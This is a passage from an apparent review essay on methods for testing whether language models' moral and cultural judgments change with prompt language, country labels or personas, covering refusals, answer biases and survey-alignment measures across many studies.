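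A model might answer 90% of prompts in one language and approve in 60% of those answers. Approvals then make up 54% of all prompts, and would make up 64% if the model had approved in every missing answer. In another language, it might answer 60% of prompts and approve in half of those answers. Approvals then make up 30% of all prompts, and would make up 70% if every missing answer were an approval. Among the recorded answers, the model is ten percentage points more approving in the first language. With the missing answers included, it could be anywhere from 34 points more approving to 16 points less, so the data don't show in which language the model is more approving.

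The distance between the two bounds equals the share of missing answers. For GPT-4 in Persian, that would be 64 percentage points, which is too wide to be of much use. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, it would be between 14 and 21 points, depending on the prompt, which is still often larger than the differences between languages.

These bounds are deliberately pessimistic, and asking again can narrow them. Suppose the researcher rewords the prompts that went unanswered in the second language, and the model now answers three quarters of them, approving in 12% of the original total and disapproving in 18%. Approvals now come to between 42% and 52%, which is below the whole range for the first language, so the approval rates differ however the model would have answered the remaining prompts. But the new wording may itself change the answers. For example, telling GPT-4 to reply as a human gets more answers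 but also changes whose opinion it gives.

Researchers can also compare only the items the model answered in both languages. This would have avoided the false difference in the ten-item questionnaire, but the result applies only to the shared items, which are probably the less sensitive ones.

### Leanings towards a word or a position

A model's answers can mislead even when it answers every question. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) repeated an earlier experiment with self-driving-car dilemmas like those Jin and colleagues used. The model had to choose between "Case 1" and "Case 2". When they renamed the cases "(A)" and "(B)", or swapped the labels, the model's preferences changed and often reversed.

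They also found that the earlier experiment hadn't distributed the victims evenly between the two cases. If the young survive more often in Case 1, a model that favours Case 1 will seem to favour the young. With balanced dilemmas, some older models had no significant preference on several of the dimensions tested. One of these was Llama 2, which picked a case in only about 80% of its replies to the original wording.

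A model's tendency to favour an option because of its place in the list distorts a comparison between languages mainly when the tendency is stronger in one language than in the other. Agarwal and colleagues guarded against this by presenting their dilemmas with the options in every possible order.

Huang shows that current models have such habits too. The study put 20 moral dilemmas to ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in 1.35 million prompts. A model that approves of an action should answer yes to "Do you approve?" and no to "Do you oppose?", but models often give the same answer to both. An invented example shows how this could pass for an effect of language:

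| | Says yes to "Do you approve?" | Says no to "Do you oppose?" | Average approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| In English | 30% | 90% | 60% |
| In French | 50% | 70% | 60% |

The model approves equally in both languages when the two questions are averaged, but it is more likely to answer "no" in English. A study would therefore find the model 20 points more permissive in French if it asked only whether the model approves, and 20 points stricter in French if it asked only whether the model opposes.

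Huang measured these leanings on a scale from −1 to 1. Without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a total lean of −0.91 when "yes" came first among the options. Reversing the order of the options showed that −0.70 of this was a pull towards the word "no", and −0.21 was a pull towards whichever option came last. Letting the model reason removed most of this lean. Claude Opus 5, at its highest reasoning setting, had only small leanings of any kind.

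Replacing "yes" and "no" with neutral letters doesn't always solve the problem. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, with reasoning turned off, showed almost no preference for either word. But when "A" stood for yes and "B" for no, and Huang balanced the letters and their order, the model still preferred to affirm whatever the question proposed, by 0.42. This preference fell to 0.13, no longer distinguishable from zero, when two fully rewritten questions replaced "approve" and "oppose". Translators who can't find a pair of opposites for "approve" and "oppose" have to rewrite the question in much the same way, and may change the size of such a preference without knowing it.

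All of these influences have the most effect when a model is nearly evenly split between answers. If a model almost always rejects an action, rewording the question will not change its answer. Unfortunately, close cases are also where researchers would most expect culture to make a difference.

There is stronger evidence that answering habits exist than that they differ between languages. Huang's dilemmas stayed in English, and only the answer words came from other languages. The most direct evidence of a difference so far comes from a side experiment with Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Nano, in which the model's bias towards one answer word over the other changed direction between languages. There are also good reasons to expect differences. Mandarin speakers usually answer a yes-or-no question by repeating its verb, and Japanese speakers use their word for "yes" to agree with a negative statement.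 There is no reason to think a model trained on such text would treat the answer words in these languages as it treats "yes" in English.

Researchers can avoid the problem by letting the model state its decision in its own words and having another model classify it. Two classifying models both found a clear decision in 97.5% of the free-text replies that Huang collected, and they agreed on 99.3% of the replies that both had scored. Those replies were in English, though. For replies in Zulu, the classifier's command of the language would become a source of error, as it may have been for Samway and colleagues.

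### When a refusal is itself an answer

So far, this section has treated refusals as missing data. A defender of cultural conditioning could reply that declining to discuss homosexuality in Arabic is itself a moral stance that follows a cultural pattern. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn mention that survey organisers routinely omit questions on taboo subjects in certain countries. A model that had learned from Arabic text that some subjects shouldn't be discussed in public might well avoid them in Arabic.

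Pistilli and colleagues also read refusals as expressing values, but they attribute those values to developers and the people who prepare their training data, who differ over which topics are fit to discuss. That would explain why the five models refused different statements. It would also mean that the refusals come from post-training, not from text written by the language's speakers.

Non-answers in human surveys could help decide between these readings. Respondents sometimes decline to answer or say they don't know, presumably more often on some subjects in some countries. If a model's refusals in Arabic followed the same pattern, that would support cultural conditioning. Wedgwood and colleagues, like most researchers in this area, removed non-answers from the human data before the comparison, so their results can't show whether the patterns match.

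Some refusals don't express a value. In Huang's study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to rate two dilemmas about a veterinarian at least 471 of 480 times under two settings. It never refused under a third setting, which gave it a fixed allowance for reasoning. It is very unlikely that this setting changed the model's values.

Researchers can report refusals without first settling what they mean. In the worked example above, they could report 54% approval, 36% disapproval and 10% no answer in the first language, against 30%, 30% and 40% in the second. The difference in approval would still depend on how refusals are interpreted, but the figures would show a 30-point difference in how often the model answers, which users would notice. When researchers report the flip rate, the share of items on which the verdict changes between two conditions, they should count changes from approval to refusal separately,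 because these may have a quite different cause from changes from approval to disapproval.

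## Do answers move towards the values of the language's speakers?

Only cultural conditioning predicts that switching the prompt to Arabic will regularly move a model's answers closer to those of Arabic speakers. Under the other three explanations, the answers could move in any direction.

### Measuring the size and direction of a shift

Wedgwood and colleagues measure both. Let *B* be the model's answer in English with no country mentioned, *R* its answer to the prompt under test, and *H* the answers of the matching group of people in the World Values Survey. With *d* as a distance from 0 to 1:

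*baseline gap = d(B, H)*

*response gap = d(R, H)*

*shift size = d(R, B)*

*directional alignment = baseline gap − response gap*

If the answer options have an order, the distance between a model's answer and a population is the average distance between that answer and each person's. If the options have no order, the distance is the share of people who chose a different answer.

Suppose a question has four ordered options, with neighbouring options a third of the scale apart. Among Arabic speakers, 40% choose the first option, 30% the second, 20% the third and 10% the fourth. A model that chooses the fourth option in English has a baseline gap of 0.67. If it chooses the second in Arabic, its response gap is 0.27, its shift size is 0.67 and its directional alignment is 0.40. No single answer could bring the gap below 0.27, because the speakers disagree with one another.

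When only the prompt language changed, GPT-5.4's average baseline gap was 0.337 and its average response gap was 0.341, so its answers were, on average, very slightly further from those of each language's speakers than they had been in English. (The paper gives the alignment as −0.005 instead of −0.004, presumably because of rounding.) But its average shift size was 0.137, which is like moving by one option on about two in five four-option questions. If every move had gone straight towards the speakers' answers, alignment would also have been 0.137, the maximum possible for a shift of that size.

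Guessing at random can bring a model closer to the population, as it can in the self-driving-car dilemmas of Jin and colleagues. In the invented example, a model that guessed at random in Arabic would have an average response gap of 0.42. Its alignment would be 0.25, because its English answer was so far off. If its English answer had been the second option, guessing at random in Arabic would give an alignment of −0.15.

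One safeguard is to compare the model's Arabic answers with those of Russian and Indian respondents, as well as those of Arabic speakers. If the model's answers have moved equally towards all three groups, the values of Arabic speakers probably aren't the reason.

### Four models in seven languages

Wedgwood and colleagues compared the four models' answers with people's for 13 language-country pairs. The pairs were Arabic with Egypt, Jordan and Morocco; English with Great Britain, Kenya and the United States; Spanish with Argentina, Colombia and Mexico; French with Canada; Hindi with India; Russian with Russia; and Chinese with China. They used four prompts, all in the pair's language. One contained only the question. The others each added a country label, told the model to answer as a person from the country (a cultural persona), or asked it to predict how someone from the country would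 answer.

| Model | Shift size, language only | Alignment, language only | Alignment, country label | Alignment, persona | Alignment, prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.137 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.105 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.128 | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.128 | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

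Changing only the prompt language moved every model's answers, but only Gemini's ended closer to those of the language's speakers, and only slightly, while Qwen's moved further away. Three of the 13 pairs are in English, so changing the language has no effect on them. If the averages include these pairs, the averages for the other languages alone would be somewhat further from zero, with the same signs.

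The models seem to have the relevant information. When asked to predict how people in a country would answer, all four came closer to the survey results, and three of them improved most for Jordan. Answers about religion were the easiest to predict. Those about trust in institutions were harder, and GPT-5.4 did not predict the unusually high trust that people in China report. Predictions helped least for Great Britain, Canada and the United States, where GPT-5.4 gained between 0.010 and 0.025, perhaps because its English answers were already closer to the survey there.

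Movements in opposite directions can cancel out, leaving an average near zero. A model's answers might move towards Arabic speakers' values on religion and away from them on trust in the courts. The results therefore count against a general movement towards speakers' values, but they don't rule out movement on a few prominent subjects. The lower scores for homosexuality and abortion under Arabic prompts in the small 2026 test may be an example.

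If text from a language's speakers were enough to align a model with their values, models built for that language should align especially well. Wedgwood and colleagues tested three such models. On predictions, the Arabic model Jais had an alignment of −0.022, while the four general models scored between 0.036 and 0.121 on the same countries. Airavata, a Hindi model, scored 0.031, about the same as Claude but well below GPT-5.4's 0.093. These specialised models are much smaller than the general ones, so the comparison provides little evidence about what effect native text could have on a model of equal size.

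A larger study of the Middle East and North Africa also suggests that prompting in the local language doesn't bring answers closer to its speakers' values. In *The Alignment Veto*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 26 models with survey answers from 16 countries on 864 questions. They scored agreement from 0 to 1, where 1 means the model's answer equals the national average. Switching from English to Arabic, Persian or Turkish lowered the score by 0.050 on average, and the score fell for nearly every model, including those specialised in Arabic. Zahraei and colleagues point out that most of the models are weaker in these languages, so the drop may reflect poor comprehension.

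### Varying answers that don't follow national differences

Much earlier models showed the same pattern. *Probing Pre-Trained Language Models for Cross-Cultural Differences in Values* (Arora, Kaffee and Augenstein, 2022) had three models fill in blanks in survey statements in 13 languages. The answers differed between languages, but none of their correlations with the World Values Survey was statistically significant. With one country per language, a correlation had to exceed roughly 0.55 to be significant, so the test could easily have missed a moderate relationship. The three models also often disagreed with one another, which would be odd if each had learned the same national values.

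*Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models* (Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues, 2022) likewise found differences between five languages that didn't match those between human respondents. Some were plain errors. One model rated the German phrase for "pure poison" as morally good, probably because the German word for poison, "Gift", looks like the English word "gift". These models were far weaker than current ones, so the two studies are mainly useful as early evidence that variation between languages need not be cultural.

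*Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity* (Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli, 2026) used a later model, GPT-4o-mini, and the official survey wordings. The model rated 13 acts from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable), ten times in each language. For countries with several survey languages, the researchers weighted the model's answers by the share of interviews held in each language. They measured how far apart each pair of countries was in the survey and in the model's answers.

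WEIRD countries were closer to the rest of the world in the model's answers than in the survey. Within each of the two groups, countries were slightly further apart than in the survey, unless they shared a language. Argentina and Chile, for example, are necessarily identical because the model's Spanish answers are used for both. The model's answers matched people's answers best in English-speaking and Western European countries.

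The results differed by subject:

- **Cheating and bribery:** The model condemned benefit fraud, fare dodging, tax cheating and bribe-taking almost everywhere, more strongly than people do.
- **Personal and bioethical questions:** On homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex, its answers varied much less than people's and stayed near the range typical of WEIRD countries.
- **Public order:** It was more accepting of suicide, prostitution and the death penalty than people outside WEIRD countries.
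- **Political violence:** It was generally more accepting than people, and its answers varied more between countries than theirs.

It is unclear whether the model was stricter or more lenient than people outside WEIRD countries on the personal and bioethical questions. Vicario and colleagues describe it as stricter. But they also say that people in WEIRD countries are more accepting of these acts, so a model that answers like people in WEIRD countries should be more lenient than people elsewhere. The contradiction seems to come from how they interpret negative differences. In the appendix, they subtract the model's score from the people's, so a negative difference means the model is more lenient. In the main text, they interpret negative differences that way for public order, but the opposite way for the personal and bioethical questions.

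The amount of variation doesn't depend on that sign, and it fits poorly with cultural conditioning. The model's answers varied less than the survey's on abortion and homosexuality, where countries differ a great deal. They varied more on political violence, which people reject nearly everywhere. Vicario and colleagues suggest that the answers depend on how the model interprets "political violence". That sounds more like a problem of wording than of values, though this category contains only one question.

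A model can flatten the differences between countries and still move its answers slightly towards the values of a language's speakers. Suppose Americans average 6 on divorce and Egyptians 2, while the model gives 6 in English and 5 in Arabic. The model shrinks the difference from four points to one, but its answer moves in the right direction. The comparison of distances between countries can't distinguish this from movement unrelated to those values, because it doesn't measure how each answer changes from the English one.

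### Language skill and self-consistency

Perhaps a model's answers move towards the values of a language's speakers only if the model is proficient in that language. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, tested this in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese with three of Google's Gemma models and three of OpenAI's. They asked each model to imagine a researcher interviewing ten representative citizens on a topic and to summarise the answers, rather than to give its own opinion. The prompt named no country. GPT-3.5 then classified each imagined citizen as for or against, and the team correlated the share in favour on each topic with the share in the survey.

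They used a regression to relate this correlation, which they call cultural alignment, to two properties of the models:

*cultural alignment = a + b × self-consistency + c × language skill*

Here *a* is each model's starting level, and *c* has a separate value for each combination of developer and language. Self-consistency measures how similar a model's stances are across different wordings of the same topics. Language skill is the model's average score on standard tests in that language.

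For Gemma, better language skill was associated with better alignment in all four languages. For OpenAI's models, *c* was 0.11 in English, −0.19 in Dutch and not clearly different from zero in Danish or Portuguese. Each developer contributed only three models, so one unusual model could change these figures considerably. Still, they don't support the idea that fluency reliably brings cultural alignment.

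Self-consistency was the stronger predictor (*b* = 0.62), partly because largely random answers can't correlate strongly with anything. All the models were less consistent than repeated samples of real survey respondents, whose scores ranged from 0.66 to 0.84, and the best cultural alignment was only about 0.4. Noise may therefore be hiding part of some models' cultural leaning. More repetitions would help to reveal it, but a better translation or a more fluent model might not.

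Rystrøm and colleagues also checked whether the models' answers were closer to the values of Americans or of people in the countries where the language is native. Five of the six models were closer to Americans in Dutch, three in Danish and none in Portuguese. Cultural conditioning can explain the Portuguese result, but it doesn't easily explain the Dutch one, particularly because Dutch speakers are concentrated in few countries.

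### Evidence of movement in the right direction

*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* reports the main contrary result. It tested eight models on ten countries and found that prompting in the local language brought answers closer to the country's survey results in over 82% of 240 comparisons. In 160 of the 240, the prompt also told the model to pretend to be from the country, and in 80 of those 160 it included real survey results from there as examples. The other 80 comparisons test language alone. For China and Germany, language alone brought answers closer in 15 of 16 cases.

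Average alignment rose modestly, from 0.812 to 0.837 for China and from 0.841 to 0.861 for Germany, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. These scores use the same kind of distance as those of Wedgwood and colleagues, so the gains of 0.024 and 0.020 are roughly comparable with their range of −0.034 to 0.012. Such consistent improvement is hard to attribute to chance.

The difference may arise because Wedgwood and colleagues asked models for one answer per question, while models in this study had to give a percentage for every option. Percentages resemble a survey result, and a model that has to supply them in Chinese may well estimate what people in China would say. That would make the task closer to prediction, which also worked best for Wedgwood and colleagues. Percentages also let a model spread its answer over several options, and a more even spread could bring it closer to many populations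 at once. Comparing the Chinese-language answers with those of German respondents, and the German-language answers with those of Chinese respondents, would show whether this happened.

*DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025) provides some further support. It found that GPT-4.1 aligned strongly with China under Chinese prompts and leaned towards the United States under English ones, though not significantly.

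Prompting in the local language seems to help models predict everyday norms only a little. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) had GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro estimate how people in named societies would rate the acceptability of behaviours such as flirting or reading a newspaper in a given situation. Local-language prompts reduced the average error by 0.02 to 0.11 points on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. They also made the models distinguish more sharply between societies, but in a test with four societies and four languages, the added differences were more accurate in only two of the four models.

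These results can be reconciled if prompting in a language helps a model recall what that language's speakers think but changes the model's own verdict much less. This would fit Ying and colleagues' finding that models sometimes recall local facts better in the local language. It is also a weaker claim than cultural conditioning, since a person can know what Egyptians think about divorce without agreeing with them.

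### What a mismatch with the survey can prove

Defenders of cultural conditioning can still reply that models learn the values of published text rather than those of the whole population. Arora and colleagues note that a small, unrepresentative group of editors writes each language edition of Wikipedia, that web text over-represents people with internet access, and that people may express themselves differently online than in surveys.

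This objection explains small movements better than movements away from the population. Suppose the model rates the acceptability of divorce at 7 in English, while Egyptians average 2 and Egyptians who write online average 4. A model that has learned from the writers will move to 4, which is closer to the population's average than 7 is. To end up further away, it would have to learn from writers who are more accepting than its English answer, or from writers so strict that it overshoots. If the population averaged 5 and the writers 1, the gap between the model and the population would grow from 2 to 4. Overshooting is plausible where sermons make up much of the text, but researchers can detect it because the answer will have passed the survey average. They should therefore report how often answers move in the right direction as well as how close they end up.

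The choice of survey respondents may matter less than expected. Most of the people in the study of everyday norms were students, so Eriksson and colleagues checked whether this explained GPT-5's poor estimates. In 54 societies, the students' averages were almost identical to those of the full samples. Asking GPT-5 specifically about students raised the correlation between its estimates and their answers only from 0.28 to 0.30. Students aren't the same as people who write online, so these results address only part of the objection.

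A second difficulty is that many languages are spoken in more than one country. In the comparison by Wedgwood and colleagues, only Canada represents French. The study of everyday norms used the same Arabic questionnaire for Algeria and Saudi Arabia, and none of the four models reproduced the difference between the two populations, even when the country was named. No model could do so from the language alone. This is a good reason not to expect a close match in Arabic, Spanish or French, but it doesn't explain the Dutch result.

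Even in a country with one language, the national average can be a poor summary of its people's values. In the German, Czech and American data that Hämmerl and colleagues used, individuals and political camps seemed to differ more within a country than the countries differed from one another. The age of the surveys is a smaller problem for now. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* compared GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 with three waves of the World Values Survey, and both models matched the newest wave best, though it ended in 2022.

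Finally, post-training may hide values that a model learned. Zahraei and colleagues found that when models refused sensitive questions, their internal probabilities tended to be closer to the survey than the answers they gave freely. So a poor match between a model's replies and a population doesn't prove that the model never learned that population's values. But values that stay hidden can't explain why a model's answers differ between, for example, Arabic and English.

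## Does naming a country have the same effect as changing the language?

If the cultural conditioning explanation is right, naming Egypt in an English prompt should have much the same effect as asking in Arabic. Using English also removes two other explanations, because the question needs no translation and the model answers in the language it usually handles best. Researchers therefore use country labels and cultural personas to separate the effect of a culture from that of its language.

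### Four versions of one question

The full design asks each question in four versions. For India and Hindi, they are:

| | No country label | Country label |
|---|---|---|
| **English** | The question in English | The question in English, plus "I am from India" |
| **Hindi** | The question in Hindi | The question in Hindi, plus "I am from India" in Hindi |

Comparing the two English versions gives the effect of the label alone. Comparing the two versions without a label gives the effect of the language, including its effect as a clue to where the user lives. Comparing the two versions with a label gives the effect the language still has when the prompt names the country.

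Cultural conditioning could work in two ways, and the labelled versions help to tell them apart. Hindi might simply be a clue that the user is Indian, in which case it should add almost nothing to a prompt that already says so. Or Hindi might call up norms learned from Hindi text, regardless of what the prompt says about the user, in which case the two labelled versions should differ. But mistranslation, weak comprehension and answering habits could also make them differ, because naming the user's country doesn't correct any of these. So if the language effect disappears once the prompt contains a label, the model was probably using the language as a clue to the user's country. If the effect remains, it could come from norms learned from Hindi text or from any of the other three causes.

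Results from country labels, personas and requests for predictions aren't interchangeable, because each gives the model a different task. For example, a model told "I am from India" might advise the user to consider her parents' wishes without giving those wishes more weight in its own judgment.

### Personal advice in ten countries

*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) applied the four-version design to ten personal dilemmas. In one, a student wants to leave a degree that their parents chose and went into debt for. In another, the user's family has begun planning a marriage to someone the user feels nothing for. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 840 responses advising users from ten countries. Two other models scored the advice from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist).

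With the country label held fixed, switching from English to the country's own language lowered Claude's average score by 0.14 points, towards collectivism. It raised Gemini's by 0.14 and GPT-5.4's by 0.09. The paper treats the shifts for Claude and Gemini as real and describes GPT-5.4 as responding only to the country label.

The statistics are too weak for that. The p-values were 0.017 for Claude, 0.034 for Gemini and 0.097 for GPT-5.4. Testing three models makes a false positive more likely, and the usual correction would require a p-value below about 0.0167. Claude's is just above that threshold and Gemini's is well above it. Jeripity Venkata applied this correction to the paper's main finding, but not here. GPT-5.4's shift was also in the same direction as Gemini's and about two thirds as large, so these results are weak evidence that Gemini responds to language and GPT-5.4 doesn't.

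Each figure below is one country's average score for the three models' advice on all ten dilemmas. The same dilemmas in English, with no country label, scored 4.23.

| Country and language | Language only | Label only, in English | Language and label |
|---|---|---|---|
| India, Hindi | 3.15 | 3.05 | 2.93 |
| China, Mandarin | 3.95 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| Mexico, Spanish | 4.05 | 3.50 | 3.52 |
| Japan, Japanese | 3.90 | 3.50 | 3.63 |
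| Germany, German | 4.10 | 4.40 | 4.15 |
| Nigeria, English | 4.17 | 3.78 | 3.77 |

Asking in Hindi had nearly the same effect as naming India. Asking in Spanish had about a quarter of the effect of naming Mexico, which makes sense if the language is a clue to the country, because Spanish speakers live in many countries. But asking in Japanese had less than half the effect of naming Japan, even though Japanese points to a single country at least as clearly as Hindi does. Naming Germany made the advice more individualist, while asking in German made it slightly less so. For China and Mexico, the language added nothing once the prompt named the country, as we would expect if it worked only as a clue.

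Nigeria's prompts were all in English, so the study unintentionally repeated some of them. The scores of 3.78 and 3.77 come from identical prompts, as do the 4.17 and the baseline of 4.23, so repeating a prompt evidently changes the score little. But nobody reworded the dilemmas, so we don't know how much scores would vary with wording alone. Jeripity Venkata also used Google Translate without back-translation, and with only ten dilemmas, one or two odd translations could affect the results.

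The baseline consists of only 30 responses, and the scoring models rated them as advice to an American because the scoring instructions always named the user's country. The same advice might be rated as more individualist if the instructions said it was for an Indian. The Nigerian score suggests that this made little difference, at least for Nigeria. Comparisons between the two labelled versions avoid this problem because the scoring instructions named the same country for both.

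Gemini shows why all four versions matter. Its advice was more collectivist in the local languages than in English when the prompt had no label, but more individualist when it had one. A study with only the unlabelled versions would have found just the shift towards collectivism. Jeripity Venkata suggests that Gemini associates native-language prompts with cultures that value autonomy more, but that doesn't fit the results for unlabelled prompts. It seems more likely that the language acts as a clue to the country when the prompt contains no other, and that something else, perhaps the translation, shifts the advice slightly towards individualism.

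### Which cue brings answers closer to people's?

Advice scores can show that naming a country and changing the language have different effects, but not which effect is closer to the values of the people concerned. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) made an early comparison between a model's answers and those of people in different countries. It gave one of Anthropic's models 2,556 questions from the World Values Survey and the Pew Research Center's international polls. When the prompt was in English and named no country, the model's answers were most like those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. When the prompt asked how someone from a named country would respond, the answers became most like that country's. When the questions were in Russian,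 Chinese or Turkish, the answers stayed closest to those of Western countries, even though native speakers had checked the translations.

One question was whether the government should be able to stop people from publicly calling for violent protests. When asked how someone from Turkey would reply, the model answered yes, as did 57% of Turkish respondents, but when asked in Turkish, it defended free speech.

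That comparison used only one model, and most of its training text and feedback was in English. *LLMs and Cultural Values*, the study by Bulté and Rigouts Terryn cited earlier for its figures on missing answers, repeated the comparison with ten models from seven developers, 11 languages and 63 questions. The researchers ran every prompt 12 times, producing 332,640 responses. They checked whether each model's answers were higher for the countries where people's answers are higher. A correlation of 1 would mean that the model reproduces the differences between countries perfectly, and 0 would mean that its differences are unrelated to the real ones.

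| Prompt | Correlation, workplace values | Correlation, World Values Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Local language, "reply from the perspective of a human" | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Local language, with a nationality | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| English, with a nationality | 0.53 | 0.44 |

Naming a nationality in English gave the best match, and adding the local language made the match worse. Except for the United States, the study has no English prompt without a nationality. The correlations didn't need one, because its answer would be the same for every country. But without one, the study can't show how far each cue moved the model's answer from the one it gives in English by default.

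On the World Values Survey questions, answers varied almost as much between prompt languages as between nationalities named in English prompts. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn conclude that most of the variation due to language is unrelated to the differences between populations and can even obscure them. That would explain why adding the local language to a nationality made the results worse. If translation errors and the model's uneven competence across languages cause much of the variation, the local language adds noise to a nationality cue that already worked.

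Language alone worked fairly well on some subjects, though. The correlation was 0.55 for the importance of religion and 0.54 for whether sex before marriage is justifiable, compared with −0.10 for the importance of knowing about science. Similarly, in the small 2026 test, Arabic mostly affected scores for religion and sex. For casual sex the correlation was 0.62, but some of that may come from the official translations, which both the models and the human respondents were given. The German survey asks about sex with frequently changing partners in fleeting relationships, which sounds worse than the English "having casual sex". If German respondents and models both react to the harsher wording, the match between their answers will have little to do with German values.

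The result for combined cues is also an average, and not every country follows it. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn separately compared each country's whole pattern of answers with the model's. When the prompt named a nationality, the correlation for China was 0.43 in English and 0.53 in Chinese. For India, it rose from 0.20 in English to 0.33 in Hindi, but for Egypt it fell from 0.48 to 0.41.

Using Chinese also had the expected effect in *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025), which varied language and persona separately and compared models' answers with those of Chinese and American respondents. On both the World Values Survey and the revised Moral Foundations Questionnaire, the models were generally closer to the Americans. Answering in Chinese made them less so, as did telling the model that it was from China. These effects were small but consistent, while combining the two cues had mixed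 results. The findings support cultural conditioning in one language. With only two countries, however, a shift away from American answers will often look like a shift towards Chinese ones, and telling the difference would require a third group of respondents.

Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*, crossed the two cues most fully. They told ten models to play an average person from each of 20 countries and tested every role in all 20 languages, so a model might have to play an Egyptian in Korean. They used the same 24 questions on workplace values as Bulté and Rigouts Terryn. Averaged over models, the answers for all 20 countries clustered near the middle of the scale, much closer together than real people's answers, so a model can evidently respond to a country label and still understate how much countries differ.

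To correct for this clustering, Sukiennik and colleagues scored each country with a ratio:

*deviation ratio = distance between the country's people and the average of all countries ÷ distance between the model's answers and the country's people*

If a model gave the world average for every country, the two distances would be equal and the ratio would be 1. The United States scored 1.99, but 15 of the 20 countries scored below 1. Taken at face value, these scores mean the models would have come closer to the people of those 15 countries by ignoring the role and giving the world average.

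That is probably too harsh. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn point out that the published human scores include undisclosed constants, so a model's scores can't be compared with them directly. An error in a constant would inflate the distance for many countries at once. The clustering is more trustworthy because a constant shifts every country equally.

The study's findings on language are less clear. It concludes that, on average, English prompts produce better alignment with all cultures than prompts in other languages do. But it also reports that matching the language to the role typically improved alignment, and that models from Chinese developers did slightly better in languages other than English and Chinese. The crossed design could have tested more specifically whether asking in Korean moves the answers of a model playing an Egyptian closer to those of Koreans, as it should if Korean carries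 Korean values.

Most of this evidence suggests that naming a country brings a model's answers closer to those of the country's people than prompting in their language does. Chinese is the most likely exception.

### Knowledge that appears only with a cue

Japanese pumpkins are mostly green. In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, and it answered "orange". When they asked about pumpkins in Japan, it answered "green". The model had the local fact, but prompting in Japanese wasn't enough to elicit it.

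They measured how common this is with seven models in English, Turkish, Russian, French and Bengali, using the four-version design with "I live in Turkey" and similar sentences as the label. Each question offered an American answer and a local one. Most models gave the local answer at least 10 percentage points more often in English with a label than in the local language without one, and in one case the gap was 68 points. The gap was smaller in larger models. For Google's Gemma 2, it was 35 points with 9 billion parameters and 22 points with 27 billion.

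Some of these questions exaggerate the label's effect. One asks which city the user probably lives in, and a prompt that says "I live in Turkey" makes it nearly obvious that the answer is Istanbul and not Chicago. On such questions, the smaller Gemma gave the local answer 43% of the time without a label and 100% with one. On questions about customs, which are closer to values, the figures were 75% and 86%. The study also used older models and didn't test moral judgments.

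Veselovsky and colleagues examined what happens inside a model, which none of the survey studies can do. They ran the smaller Gemma on the Russian version of a question and copied its internal state at one layer into a run on the English version. At certain middle layers, this made the model give the Russian answer to the English question, for example choosing "Sergey" over "George" as a common name. When they instead copied the state from a prompt with a country label into a run without one, the effect appeared at the same layers and was stronger.

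The prompt language and the country label seem to act on the same part of the model, but the language has a weaker effect, as we would expect if it is mainly a clue to the country. In further tests, adding a single word for a local dish, city, currency or object greatly narrowed the gap. An Arabic speaker who mentions a local custom while describing a family quarrel may therefore get a more local answer than one who doesn't. Studies that use translated English dilemmas without such words may underestimate how much answers change in ordinary use. It is an open question whether the same mechanism affects moral judgments as well as names and customs.

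### Native speakers and native language

*Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (Won and Hu, 2026) compared prompting a model in a language with asking it to answer as a native speaker of that language. This might seem a fairer comparison than naming a country, since "a native Korean speaker" and a Korean prompt both point to Korean speakers. The study used 600 questions about friends, family, partners and work from an English-language advice forum. It covered 13 languages and eight models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5. In one condition, the model received the question in, say, Korean and answered in Korean, and the researchers translated the answer into English. In the other, the model received the question in English and answered in English as a native Korean speaker.

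One question was about a boyfriend who answers every complaint with "I didn't mean to". When GPT-5.5 answered in Korean, it suggested telling him that the feedback was meant to help the relationship. When it answered in English with the persona of a native Korean speaker, it suggested telling him to take responsibility. Across all the questions, the persona answers contained more friendly and supportive words but less concrete advice, less attention to the other person's feelings and less help with planning what to do.

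Won and Hu also made the models choose between three kinds of action.

| Recommended action | English | Native language | Native-speaker persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confront the person or go to an authority | 34.1% | 28.8% | 32.3% |
| Redirect, for example through compromise or mediation | 52.0% | 57.6% | 53.4% |
| Withdraw | 13.9% | 13.5% | 14.3% |

Changing the prompt language and adding a persona both moved the models away from confrontation, but the persona had only about a third as much effect. Languages with more confrontation in one condition often had more in the other. In a smaller test, rewording the persona did not change the main pattern.

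The persona's answers may be close to the English ones only because they are also in English. The native-language condition uses translated questions, and Won and Hu used a fairly small translation model. In most languages, personas chose confrontation more often than native-language generation did. When Won and Hu repeated the analysis with only the best translations, the direction of the difference stayed the same in all 12 non-English languages. But they selected those translations by comparing embeddings after back-translation, and a translation that drops a "not" can pass that check.

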